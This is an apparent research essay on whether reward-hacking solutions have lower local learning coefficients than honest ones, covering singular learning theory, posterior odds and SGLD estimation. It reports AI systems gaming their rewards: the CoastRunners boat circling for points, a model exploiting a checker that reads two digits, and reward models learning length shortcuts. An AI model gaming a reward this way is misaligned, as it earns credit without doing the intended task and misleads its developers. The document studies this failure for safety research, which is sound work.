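# Local learning coefficient estimates for reward-hacking and honest trained solutions

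## What is compared, and what the local learning coefficient measures

The local learning coefficient (LLC, written λ) describes how much a trained neural network's parameters can vary around their trained values with little loss in performance. A lower coefficient means that more of the nearby parameter settings do almost as well. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. Reward hacking is a failure of training in which a system earns high training reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward, without doing the intended task. Comparing the LLC of a solution that hacks the reward with that of one that does the task would show which has more of these nearby settings. If training tends to end where there are more of them, a lower coefficient for hacks would make hacks more likely than their reward alone suggests.

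### A boat that circles for points

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The goal is to finish the course quickly, but players score by hitting targets along the route. The researchers had assumed that a good score would mean good racing. Instead, the trained agent circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than is possible by completing the course normally. DeepMind (2020) attributes this behaviour to the reward itself, because the points for targets had changed which behaviour was optimal.

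A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, and one setting of all *d* of them is a point *w* in a *d*-dimensional space. Training moves this point in small steps so as to lower a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one moment of training. In reinforcement learning the network encodes a policy, a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation, and the environment pays out rewards as the agent acts. The expected return R(w) is the reward that the policy collects on average over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, use regret as the loss:

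G(w) = R_max − R(w)

Here R_max is the best expected return that any parameter setting can reach. Zero regret means that no setting of the network does better.

The boat case involves two rewards, each with its own regret. The proxy reward is what training computes, here the game's points. The intended reward would score what the designers wanted, here a fast finish. The circling boat has low proxy regret and high intended regret. A boat that races properly is an honest solution, meaning a parameter setting that earns its reward by doing the intended task. It still has some proxy regret, because circling in the lagoon scores more points than racing the course.

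A hack need not outscore the honest solution. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) contains a useful contrast. In one of its experiments, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) asks a language model for a twelve-digit answer made of 1s and 2s, and the program that awards the reward reads only the last two digits. For any prompt, 1,024 different final answers earn full reward and one of them is right. Reward cannot separate the honest solution from the hack here, so if training favours one of them, the reason lies elsewhere, for instance in the starting point or in the geometry around each solution. (The count of 1,024 is a count of answers. It gives no direct information about how many parameter settings produce them.)

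Distinguishing reward-hacking solutions from honest ones requires a behavioural test. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) labels a response as a hack if it earns the proxy reward but fails once the experimenters close the loophole. The LLC cannot replace such a test because it describes the loss landscape around a checkpoint whose behaviour researchers have already classified.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of local learning coefficient estimates for reward-hacking and honest checkpoints of a language model. The closest direct evidence is the gridworld study by Elliott and colleagues. Its agents had lower estimated coefficients while they headed for a corner than after they had learned to head for the goal, but the reward in that study had no flaw to exploit.

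### Volume near a solution

Take a checkpoint w* that sits at a local minimum of the loss L, so that no nearby setting does better. Choose a small tolerance ε and collect all the nearby settings whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. Their total volume is V(ε). As the tolerance tightens, the volume shrinks towards zero, and the LLC is the rate at which it does so. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt a theorem of Watanabe's to the neighbourhood of a single point. As ε goes to zero,

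V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant, λ is the local learning coefficient and m, a positive whole number, is the multiplicity. When m is 1 the logarithm drops out and the volume is simply proportional to ε^λ. Tightening the tolerance a hundredfold then divides the volume by 100^λ. Lau and colleagues also give a reading in terms of information: λ is roughly the number of extra bits it takes to specify the acceptable region each time the tolerance halves. A solution with a low λ loses room slowly.

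Four loss functions of two parameters, *a* and *b*, illustrate what the formula measures. Both parameters range from −1 to 1, and the minimum considered is at the origin.

For a² + b², the acceptable settings fill a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1.

When the loss is a² alone, *b* has no effect on it. The acceptable settings form a strip of width 2√ε that runs the whole length of the square, with area 4√ε, so λ = 1/2.

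For a²b², the loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the acceptable region is a cross with arms along both axes. This region is where |ab| < √ε, and its area within the square is 4√ε · (1 − ½ log ε). For small ε the logarithmic term dominates, so the area is approximately 2√ε · (−log ε). So λ is again 1/2, but the multiplicity is 2. The extra logarithm comes from where the two arms meet.

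For a⁴ + b⁴, the origin is the only minimum, so neither parameter is free. But each can move up to about ε^(1/4) from zero, much further than in the first case. The area is about 3.71 · √ε, so λ is again 1/2, with multiplicity 1.

| Loss | Area at ε = 0.01 | Area at ε = 0.0001 | Area shrinks by a factor of | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 0.0314 | 0.000314 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| a² (*b* free) | 0.400 | 0.0400 | 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
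| a²b² | 1.32 | 0.224 | 5.9 | 1/2 | 2 |
| a⁴ + b⁴ | 0.371 | 0.0371 | 10 | 1/2 | 1 |

A lower coefficient guarantees more room only when the tolerance is very small, because the coefficient is an exponent and the constant c can outweigh it at larger tolerances. For example, if one solution has volume 0.001 · ε^(1/2) and another has volume ε, the first has the lower coefficient but has the larger volume only when ε is below one in a million. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the volume itself, and mostly replaces the loss with a measure of how far the network's output probabilities have moved. Its results and LLC estimates can therefore rank two networks differently and both be correct.

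### Why curvature does not give the coefficient

An older way to compare solutions is by flatness, usually with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A flat minimum is not the same thing as a low LLC, as the small examples show.

Replacing a² + b² with 100a² + b² makes the minimum much sharper in one direction and turns the disc into an ellipse with a tenth of the area. The higher curvature changes the constant c, but the area is still proportional to ε, so the exponent λ is still 1.

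The opposite failure occurs with a⁴ + b⁴. All its second derivatives vanish at the origin, so the Hessian is the zero matrix, and counting the directions with non-zero curvature would give an effective dimension of zero. Yet the acceptable area still shrinks as √ε, so the coefficient is 1/2. Lau and colleagues use a²b⁴ as one of their examples, and its Hessian at the origin is also zero, but its coefficient is 1/4. Two minima with the same Hessian can therefore have different coefficients, because the Hessian leaves out higher-order terms.

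The problem also affects a standard flatness score, the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant. When the loss has no curvature in some direction, the determinant is zero and its logarithm is undefined. Lau and colleagues point out that this happens in neural networks. They also prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss. Hessian scores lack this property because rescaling a network's weights can change its measured sharpness without changing its outputs.

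### Effective dimensionality and singular models

In the first example two parameters had to be right and λ was 1, and in the second one parameter had to be right and λ was 1/2. The effective dimensionality, 2λ, generalises this count. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* describes it as the number of weights that have to be "guessed correctly". In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a podcast interview, Murfet gives the example of a loss with ten parameters that is a sum of eight squares. Two parameters are free, λ is 8/2 = 4, and the effective dimensionality is eight. The effective dimensionality need not be a whole number (for a²b⁴ it is 1/2), so it is better to think of it as a rate of shrinkage than as a list of particular weights.

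If the loss curves upwards like a bowl in every direction, the effective dimensionality equals the full parameter count *d*. This is true of regular models, in which different parameters always give different predictions and any small change in the parameters changes the predictions to first order. All other models, including neural networks, are called singular. For example, a ReLU unit, a common component of neural networks, passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so the network computes the same function if the unit's incoming weights and bias are doubled and its outgoing weights are halved.

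Murfet considers that symmetry uninteresting because it is present in nearly every region of parameter space. The theory is useful because different kinds of solution have different further degeneracies, that is, different ways for the parameters to move without changing the model. The loss a²b² is a small example. It is the average squared error of a network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, when the correct output is always zero and the inputs have mean square 1. At the origin, either weight can move alone without raising the loss, but moving both raises it.

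Nobody can work out the volume by hand for a real network, so researchers estimate λ by running a noisy sampler around the checkpoint. In Bayesian learning, λ appears in the free energy formula as a complexity penalty that is traded off against the loss.

### A coefficient belongs to a point and a loss

The LLC, λ, is a property of one parameter setting under one loss, so there is no single "LLC of reward hacking".

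Two checkpoints can behave identically and have coefficients that differ by a factor of two. Suppose a model outputs a·b² times its input, the correct output is always zero, and the squared-error loss is a²b⁴. At the origin, λ is 1/4. At a = 0, b = 0.5, the model also outputs zero for every input, but nearby the loss behaves like a constant times a², so λ is 1/2. Elliott and colleagues saw something similar late in training, when the estimate drifted down while the policy barely changed.

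The way a model encodes its functions matters too. Partly in answer to a criticism by Skalse, Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single parameter that blends a simple function with a random lookup table:

f(x, w) = w⁸ · f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) · f₂(x)

The simple function f₁ sits at w = 1 and has λ = 1/2. The lookup table f₂ sits at w = 0, where w⁸ is almost flat, and has λ = 1/16. The function that is easier to describe in words has the higher coefficient. They concede that the example is contrived and suspect that real networks behave more sensibly. Still, it shows that a shorter description alone does not establish a lower λ, so we cannot infer one for the boat just because "circle and hit targets" may be a shorter description than "race well".

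The local learning coefficient is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint that minimises one regret may not minimise the other. The circling boat may well be at a local minimum of proxy regret. But if some small change that nudges it towards the finish would lower its regret under the intended reward, its coefficient under that loss is undefined. Elliott and colleagues compare agents trained under different settings by measuring all of them on one fixed loss, which they can do because the relevant minima in their environment are the same for every setting they use. The minima for a proxy reward and an intended reward are not guaranteed to be the same.

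A checkpoint that minimises both regrets can still have a different coefficient for each. For example, an idealised checkpoint might always answer correctly when the checker reads only two of the twelve digits. Nearby parameter settings that spoil only the other ten digits do not raise proxy regret, so they count towards the volume under the proxy. Under the intended reward these settings produce errors, so a tight tolerance excludes them. Every correct answer passes the checker, so proxy regret never exceeds intended regret, and the acceptable region under the proxy contains the one under the intended reward. The honest checkpoint's λ on the proxy loss is therefore at most its λ on the intended loss, and the proxy volume around it includes settings that hack the checker.

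## What theory says a lower coefficient would imply about which solution training prefers

Whether training is more likely to end at the solution with the lower local learning coefficient depends on how learning works. The theorems below, from singular learning theory, apply to Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all parameter settings and shifts it as data arrive. Gradient descent instead moves a single setting in small steps, so applying the theorems to it relies on analogy and some experiments.

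### The free energy formula

Bayesian learning starts from a prior φ(w), a probability density over parameter settings before any data. After n data points, each setting has weight

φ(w) · exp(−n · L_n(w))

where L_n(w) is its average loss on those points. Rescaling the weights so that they add up to one gives the posterior. Small differences in loss count for more as data accumulate. If one setting has an average loss 0.01 higher than another's, the data cut its relative weight by a factor of 2.7 at n = 100 and by about 22,000 at n = 1,000.

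To compare two solutions, we add up the weight in a small region U around each one. This total is Z_n(U), and the free energy is F_n(U) = −log Z_n(U), with natural logarithms throughout. The region with lower free energy therefore has more posterior probability.

The coefficient enters through the volume formula. First take the solution's own factor, exp(−n · L_n(w*)), out of the total. Each nearby setting then contributes exp(−n × its excess loss), which is close to one if the excess is well below 1/n and close to zero if it is well above. The remaining sum is therefore roughly the volume of settings within a tolerance of ε = 1/n. With multiplicity 1, that volume is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives

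F_n(U) ≈ n · L_n(w*) + λ · log n + constant

The constant accounts for the prior density at the solution and for c from the volume formula. Watanabe proved the result for singular models, where one also subtracts (m − 1) · log log n if the multiplicity m is above 1.

The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only with log n. Complexity can therefore determine which solution is favored when there is little data or the losses are nearly equal. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk published by FAR.AI, explains this as uncertainty, since a small dataset gives too little evidence that the narrower solution is better and so most of the probability is on the broader one.

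### From losses to rewards

Ordinary Bayesian learning needs a probability for the data under each parameter setting, and a reward is not a probability. Elliott and colleagues bridge the gap with a rule from control theory, the Kalman–Todorov duality, which makes probability proportional to e^(−cost). Their data points are trajectories, the full record of one episode's states, observations and actions. The cost of a trajectory τ is its own regret,

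g(τ) = V*(s₀) − r(τ)

where r(τ) is the return it earned and V*(s₀) is the best expected return from its starting state s₀. The posterior weight of a policy's parameters is then φ(w) · exp(−n · G_n(w)), with G_n(w) an estimate of regret from n trajectories.

That estimate needs a correction, because earlier versions of the agent collected the trajectories and would have chosen different actions from the candidate policy. Importance weighting multiplies each trajectory's regret by the ratio of two probabilities:

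G_n(w) = (1/n) · Σ [q_w(τᵢ) / q_wᵢ(τᵢ)] · g(τᵢ)

Here q_w(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the candidate, and q_wᵢ(τ) is its probability under the policy that collected it. For example, a trajectory with regret 0.3 counts as 0.6 if its probability is 0.02 under the candidate and 0.01 under the policy that collected it. The environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio, so only the two policies' action probabilities matter. The average of the estimate over possible datasets equals the true regret.

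With this posterior, Elliott and colleagues prove that a small region around a local minimum w₀ of the regret has free energy

F_n(U) = n · G_n(w₀) + λ · log n + smaller terms

where λ now describes the regret landscape. The proof needs two main assumptions.

One assumption is that no possible trajectory earns more than the best expected return from its starting state. This can fail when the environment is random. If a door is equally likely to open onto a room worth 1 or a room worth 0, the best expected return is 0.5, but an agent that gets the first room earns 1. The assumption holds when the environment responds deterministically and some parameter setting is optimal. For example, it holds for a language model whose answers are graded by a fixed program, provided some parameter setting always gets full marks.

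The other assumption, relative finite variance, matters at local minima that are not global. It requires that, for small moves away from such a minimum, the noise in the estimated change in regret shrink along with the change itself. Ties between bad options violate this requirement. Suppose a policy splits its choices between two routes that both miss the goal. Shifting probability from one route to the other leaves expected regret the same but still changes the estimate from any finite set of trajectories. This problem does not arise at a global minimum, because every trajectory an optimal policy produces has zero regret.

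The variance condition matters for reward hacking because a hack and an honest solution with different proxy rewards cannot both be global minima, so the condition must be checked for whichever earns less proxy reward. The gridworld's corner-seeking policies appear to fail the condition, since many shortest paths lead to the corner and all of them miss a goal that lies elsewhere. Elliott and colleagues note that a version of the formula that uses the true regret G instead of the estimate G_n holds at every local minimum without the condition.

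The theorem also requires the policy to depend analytically on the parameters, which roughly means that a power series describes it near each point. Networks with certain kinds of smooth units satisfy this. The gridworld network uses ReLU units, which have a kink at zero, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

### Odds between a hack and an honest solution

Both free energies must use the proxy regret, because that is what training lowers. Let δλ = λ_honest − λ_hack, which is positive when the hack is simpler, and δG = G_hack − G_honest, which is positive when the hack earns less proxy reward. Subtracting one free energy from the other and dropping the constants gives the posterior odds of hack to honest:

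odds ≈ n^δλ · e^(−n · δG)

When the two solutions earn equal proxy reward, the exponential factor is 1 and the odds are n^δλ in favor of the solution with the lower coefficient. With n = 10,000, the odds favor the hack by 10,000 to 1 if δλ = 1 and by 100 to 1 if δλ = 0.5. The twelve-digit task, whose grader reads only two digits, is an example.

The comparison is free of sampling noise only if both solutions are optimal under the proxy, so that their estimated regrets are exactly zero. If two solutions tie at a lower score, their estimated regrets differ by chance, and the effect on the log-odds grows with the square root of n. For example, if the difference per trajectory has a standard deviation of 0.1, the log-odds at n = 10,000 have a standard deviation of 10, while a one-unit gap in λ contributes only 9.2.

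**When the hack earns more return**, as with the boat circling in its lagoon, δG is negative and the exponential factor favours the hack. At large n, the hack is preferred whatever its coefficient, and a higher coefficient can only delay this. For example, if the hack earns 0.05 more return per episode but its coefficient is 10 higher, the honest solution is preferred until n is about 1,460. If the hack also has the lower coefficient, the honest solution is never preferred.

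**The hack earns less but is simpler.** The hack leads at first and loses at large n. The switch comes at the critical sample size n*, where the two terms balance:

n* / log n* = δλ / δG

In the gridworld study, the mean estimates were 126.17 for corner-seeking policies and 328.69 for goal-seeking ones, which gives a δλ of 202.5. Neither policy is a hack, so this gap is only an example. With an illustrative δG of 0.05, the right-hand side is 4,050 and n* is about 43,000 trajectories. The switch is abrupt, because another 1,000 trajectories multiply the odds in favour of the honest solution by more than 10^19. By a million trajectories, a hack that earns 0.05 less would need a coefficient about 3,600 lower to remain favoured.

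The value of n* also depends on the units of reward. Doubling every reward leaves both coefficients and the best policy unchanged, but it doubles δG and lowers n* to about 20,000.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply this last case to AI alignment. They suppose that developers have specified the desired behaviour perfectly, so that the aligned solution alone has the lowest possible training loss. A simpler, misaligned solution can still hold most of the posterior while n is below the critical size. More accurate training data would not solve this problem by itself, because the data already favour the aligned solution but there are too few of them. They also expect methods that shrink a trained model for use on small devices to make the problem worse, since these give up some performance to reduce complexity.

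The argument is sound for Bayesian learning, given the gap in λ. But it applies when the objective is correct and training has not yet fully learned it. In reward hacking the objective itself is flawed, and when the flaw makes the hack the best-scoring solution, more data favor the hack.

### How errors in the coefficient change the odds

Because δλ is an exponent, an error in it multiplies the odds by n raised to the size of the error.

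| Error in δλ | Odds change at n = 1,000 | At n = 10,000 | At n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 times | 2.5 times | 4.0 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 5 | 10^15 times | 10^20 times | 10^30 times |

When the two solutions earn equal reward and the true gap is small, an error of a few units can make the estimate favor the wrong one. For example, if the true gap is 2 and the estimate is 3 units too low, the estimated odds at n = 10,000 are 10,000 to 1 against the hack, when they should be 100 million to 1 in its favor. The same error wouldn't change the sign of a large gap, but the resulting odds would still be unreliable.

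The critical sample size n* is much less sensitive to small changes in δλ when δλ is large. Adding 5 to the gridworld δλ raises n* only from about 43,200 to 44,400. Variation between training runs matters more. Across 25 models, the standard deviation of the estimates was 47 for corner-seeking policies and 85 for goal-seeking ones, so a pair of checkpoints could easily have a δλ of 100, which would put n* near 20,000.

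### Would a hack have the lower coefficient?

A reward hack may be simpler than an honest solution because one trick can replace many skills. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that human values may involve many contingent rules, edge cases and fine moral distinctions, while a heuristic that satisfies the specification on most training inputs may need far fewer effective parameters. Elliott and colleagues similarly suggest that when agents are trained in many environments, acquiring resources may help in nearly all of them, and that one habit may be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each.

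A hack could plausibly lower λ by letting some weights vary without changing the network's function. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* gives the example of a dead ReLU unit, which outputs zero on every input, so its outgoing weights can take any value. If a hack makes the part of the network that performs a skill inactive, the weights there may become free in the same way, and in simple cases each freed direction lowers λ by one half.

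The opposite case starts from a pretrained language model, which can already write code or solve equations before reinforcement learning begins. An honest solution can use those abilities with little change, while a hack may need extra machinery to recognise the grader, find the loophole and exploit it.

That argument conflates the coefficient, which depends on what the finished solution needs, with how much of the solution training had to add. Skills that the model already had still count towards the honest solution's λ if small changes to them would lower its reward. Pretraining puts the honest solution closer to the starting point, an effect that belongs to the prior in the free energy formula. The hack has the higher coefficient only if it needs most of the same skills plus the exploit. This could happen because the loophole exists in only some tasks, because carrying out the exploit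 takes skill, or because the training loss also penalises departures from the pretrained model's behaviour.

An example with invented numbers shows that either the hack or the honest solution can have the lower λ, depending on how many tasks contain the loophole. Suppose ten tasks each need a separate skill that adds 10 to λ, so the honest solution has λ = 100. An exploit adds 15, and a detector for when the exploit will work adds 5. If the loophole exists in every task, the model needs no detector and no skills, and the hack has λ = 15. If it exists in five tasks, the hack still needs the other five skills and has λ = 50 + 15 + 5 = 70. If it exists in only one task, the hack has λ = 90 + 15 + 5 = 110, which is higher than the honest solution's. The comparison favors the hack less if skills share weights, because dropping one task then frees few weights, since other tasks still use them.

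A hack that works everywhere and takes little skill is the most likely kind to be simpler than the honest solution, while a selective hack in a capable model could well be more complex. Both claims are conjectures until someone measures λ.

A low coefficient could also help create the flaw in the reward. Many language models learn from a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences to score answers. Elliott and colleagues suggest that if a rule such as "longer responses are better" fits the preference data about as well as an accurate judgement of quality, the free energy formula favours the simpler rule. The language model then trains against a reward that already contains the shortcut. In that case the relevant coefficient is the reward model's, and the language model that exploits the shortcut could have a high or low coefficient.

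### From the posterior to gradient descent

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compared the formula with both kinds of learning in a network small enough to analyse exactly. The network is trained to reconstruct six inputs after compressing them into two hidden units. At several of the solutions, its weights form regular polygons when drawn as arrows in the plane. The pentagon solution represents five of the inputs, with λ = 7 and a loss of 0.0687. The hexagon solution represents all six, with λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.0482.

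With only the loss and λ terms, the formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at n = 445. Chen and colleagues also included a constant for the prior, which disfavors the hexagon because its weights are larger, and this moved the prediction to 601. When they sampled from the posterior, using ten datasets at each sample size, they saw the switch between 600 and 700. The formula without constants predicted the order of the two solutions correctly but put the switch about a quarter too early.

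When Chen and colleagues trained networks with gradient descent on 1,000 data points, past the dataset size at which the posterior switches, they never saw one go from pentagon to hexagon. They suggest that two regions can be too far apart, or separated by too high a loss barrier, for training to move between them at a reasonable rate. A simple hack could persist for the same reason long after the posterior had shifted to a better-scoring honest solution.

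Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis holds that when training jumps from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same switch at some sample size n, though training need not reproduce every switch the posterior makes. In their runs the estimated coefficient rose at every jump, as expected under the hypothesis. Their calculations support a matching Bayesian switch for all but two kinds of jump. For those two, the switch would occur at such a small n that slight changes in λ or in the constants could remove it.

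The gridworld study allows a rough check on timing. To compare the two processes, Elliott and colleagues count n as the number of trajectories per gradient step times the number of steps. Their agents used 9,600 trajectories per step, so the example value of n* = 43,000 would be reached before the fifth step. Yet one agent was still heading for the corner at step 2,000, after about 19 million trajectories. The formula would put the switch that late only if δG were about 0.0002. The real gap must be far larger, since such a policy misses the goal in roughly four levels out of ten, by a simple count of positions. The formula may predict the order in which policies appear, but n* does not predict how long training takes.

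For language models, the starting point may matter more than the two leading terms. One crude way to represent pretraining is a Gaussian prior centred on the pretrained weights. If the prior has standard deviation 0.1, and the honest solution is at distance 1 and the hack at distance 2, the prior adds 150 to the log-odds in favour of honesty. At n = 10,000, the hack needs a coefficient about 16 units lower to offset this. If the distances are swapped, the prior favours the hack by the same amount. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that changing the prior can delay a switch between solutions or prevent it altogether. The prior's effect stays fixed as n grows, so it matters most in short runs, where gradient descent also has the least time to move between solutions.

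Multiplicity has a smaller but not negligible effect. One extra unit of m multiplies a solution's weight by log n, or about 9 at n = 10,000.

In reinforcement learning, each policy depends on the trajectories before it, but the theorem treats trajectories as independent draws from a given sequence of policies. The posterior and gradient descent can also treat rarely tried exploits differently. Suppose an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each episode. After 10,000 episodes, it will be absent from about 99% of datasets. A candidate policy that always uses the exploit then has an estimated regret of zero, because no trajectory in the data shows it scoring badly, and the posterior gives it high weight even if it does. The same data give gradient descent no reward signal for the exploit. Whether training samples a hack at all can therefore matter more than the hack's coefficient.

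Despite these gaps, some evidence suggests that gradient descent is itself biased towards low coefficients. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with different optimiser settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were all associated with lower LLC estimates, even though the training loss fell to nearly zero in most runs. That resembles the equal-reward case, in which the loss does not distinguish between the solutions. It also means that the strength of the bias depends on the optimiser, so the same gap in λ between a hack and an honest solution could matter more in one training run than in another.

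## How Langevin sampling estimates the coefficient, and how accurate it is where the answer is known

Researchers estimate a trained network's coefficient by letting its parameters wander randomly near the checkpoint and recording how much the loss rises. A smaller rise gives a lower estimate.

### From an average loss to an exponent

The estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced is

λ̂ = nβ · (mean sampled loss − loss at the checkpoint)

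The samples come from a local version of the posterior, in which a setting w has weight

exp(−nβ · L_n(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²)

The inverse temperature nβ is the weight of the loss relative to the noise in the sampling. The localisation strength γ is the strength of the penalty on distance from the checkpoint w*, which keeps the samples nearby.

This average yields λ because of the volume formula. Suppose the volume of settings within a tolerance ε is c · ε^λ. The volume of settings whose excess loss is very close to ε is then proportional to ε^(λ−1), and the posterior, if we ignore the localisation, multiplies this by e^(−nβε). The excess loss of a random sample therefore follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. The constant c cancels, so curvature that changes only c does not affect the answer.

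Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n. Watanabe had shown that at this temperature the posterior average of n · L_n(w) has the same two leading terms as the free energy, n · L_n(w*) + λ · log n. Subtracting the first term and dividing by log n gives the estimator above. Under the theory's conditions, the estimator's bias vanishes as n grows.

The bias vanishes slowly, however. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives it as proportional to 1/log(nβ), and notes that a larger nβ makes the samples move less and the estimate noisier. For the loss a²b², where λ is 1/2 and the multiplicity is 2, perfect sampling with a million data points would still give about 0.42. The particular dataset can also add a random error. In Lau and colleagues' expansion, its typical size is about √(λ / (2 log n)), or roughly 3 units when λ is 300 and n is a million. An error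 of that size is negligible compared with the gridworld gap of about 200 but would matter for a gap of 2.

### One step of the sampler

The sampler is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at the checkpoint and repeats one update, with a small step size η:

w_(t+1) = w_t − (η/2) · nβ · ∇L_B(w_t) + (η/2) · γ · (w* − w_t) + √η · ξ_t

The first change is a gradient step, which lowers the loss on a minibatch B, a small random portion of the data. The second pulls the parameters back towards the checkpoint. The third adds independent Gaussian noise ξ_t to every parameter. The noise raises the loss and the gradient steps lower it, until the loss settles above its value at the checkpoint.

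The full procedure has four steps:

1. Start a chain at the checkpoint and run the update thousands of times, recording the minibatch loss at each step.
2. Discard the early part of the chain, called the burn-in, while the loss is still climbing.
3. Average the remaining losses, over several independent chains if possible.
4. Subtract the checkpoint's own loss and multiply by nβ.

Recording the losses requires no extra computation, because computing the gradient already involves calculating them. Lau and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 draws each on a small language model. For the networks with known coefficients, they ran one long chain per network and kept only the last tenth of it. They recommend lengthening the chain until the loss is completely flat, because even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. A negative estimate means that the chain found parameters with lower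 loss than the checkpoint, so either the checkpoint was not a minimum or the chain was too weakly localised around it.

### A one-parameter example

Take a single parameter *a* with loss a² and a checkpoint at a = 0, where λ is 1/2. With n = 10,000, nβ is 10,000/9.21, or about 1,086. Let γ be 1. The local posterior is proportional to exp(−(nβ + γ/2) · a²), a Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβ + γ). The mean loss is the mean of a², which equals that variance, so

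λ̂ = nβ / (2nβ + γ) = 1,086 / 2,173 ≈ 0.4998

Making the minimum a hundred times sharper, with loss 100a², moves the estimate even closer to 1/2. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the formula for many parameters, which sums one such term for each direction of curvature. A direction with strong curvature adds almost 1/2 and a free direction adds nothing. A direction with faint curvature adds something in between, although in the exact theory it would add the full 1/2.

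That calculation assumes perfect samples from the posterior. SGLD takes steps of fixed size, so each step deviates slightly from the path that continuous motion would follow. For this quadratic loss, these deviations multiply the estimate from a long chain by exactly 1/(1 − ηh/4), where h = 2nβ + γ.

| Step size η | Steps to come within 5% of the final value | Long-run estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | about 13,800 | 0.4998 |
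| 0.00001 | about 137 | 0.5025 |
| 0.0001 | about 13 | 0.528 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1.09 |
| 0.002 | never | diverges |

Too large a step inflates the estimate, and beyond a threshold the chain diverges. If the step is too small, the chain needs a very long run to reach the right answer, and stopping early underestimates λ. Minibatches add further noise to the gradient, which the table does not include. The original form of SGLD shrinks the step towards zero during the run, which removes the bias, but LLC estimates normally hold the step constant.

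In a real network, the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. The sharpest direction limits the step size, so a sampler with a single step size needs a long chain to explore the flattest directions. Preconditioned samplers reduce this problem by giving each parameter its own step size. The most common variant uses a rule from the optimiser RMSProp, dividing each parameter's step by the recent root-mean-square size of its gradient. Elliott and colleagues used this sampler in the gridworld, with regret as the loss, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses it on transformer language models.

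### Validation on deep linear networks

Checking the estimator requires networks whose coefficient is known, and deep linear networks are the most realistic of these. They multiply the input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinear units in between. Such a network can only compute what a single matrix could, but many combinations of weight matrices give the same product, so its loss landscape is highly degenerate. The loss a²b² comes from the smallest such network.

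In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest coefficient among the best solutions of any deep linear network. For two 10-by-10 matrices whose correct product has rank 5, the formula gives λ = 47. A regular model, also with 200 parameters, would have λ = 100.

Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about a thousand to 100 million parameters, and compared the estimates with Aoyagi's values. They plotted the relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ, for each class and judged the estimates accurate across the range. The estimates remained accurate when they first trained the network by gradient descent and estimated the coefficient at the minimum it found. This test is more relevant to a trained checkpoint, whose exact minimum is unknown.

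| Parameters | Step size | Steps per chain | Networks reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10 thousand | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 thousand | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 |

The last class has the fewest results. Lau and colleagues cite both limited computing resources and chains that diverged, but don't say how many networks are missing for each reason. If many are missing because their chains diverged, the reported accuracy describes only networks on which the sampler was stable.

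To detect an unstable chain, they borrow a test from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), an older sampler that rejects some proposed steps to correct for numerical error. They compute the probability that MALA would have accepted each SGLD step, but they reject nothing. An average of 0.9 to 0.95 is their target. A lower value indicates numerical error, which calls for a smaller step. (Their written advice is to increase the step in that case. This seems to be a slip, since they attribute numerical error to steps that are too large.)

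They tuned the sampler once per size class, but the acceptance probabilities still varied widely within a class, with a tail of low values. Settings that work for one network may therefore fail on another of the same size. The same could happen with a reward-hacking and an honest checkpoint, so each needs its own diagnostics even when the settings are identical.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) also tested whether minibatches distort the result. On a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, it compared SGLD with MALA, which used the full dataset at every step. The estimates agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 points, and SGLD needed far less computation on the large ones. This is good evidence that minibatch noise and step-size error were small there, but both methods use the same estimator and would share any error in it.

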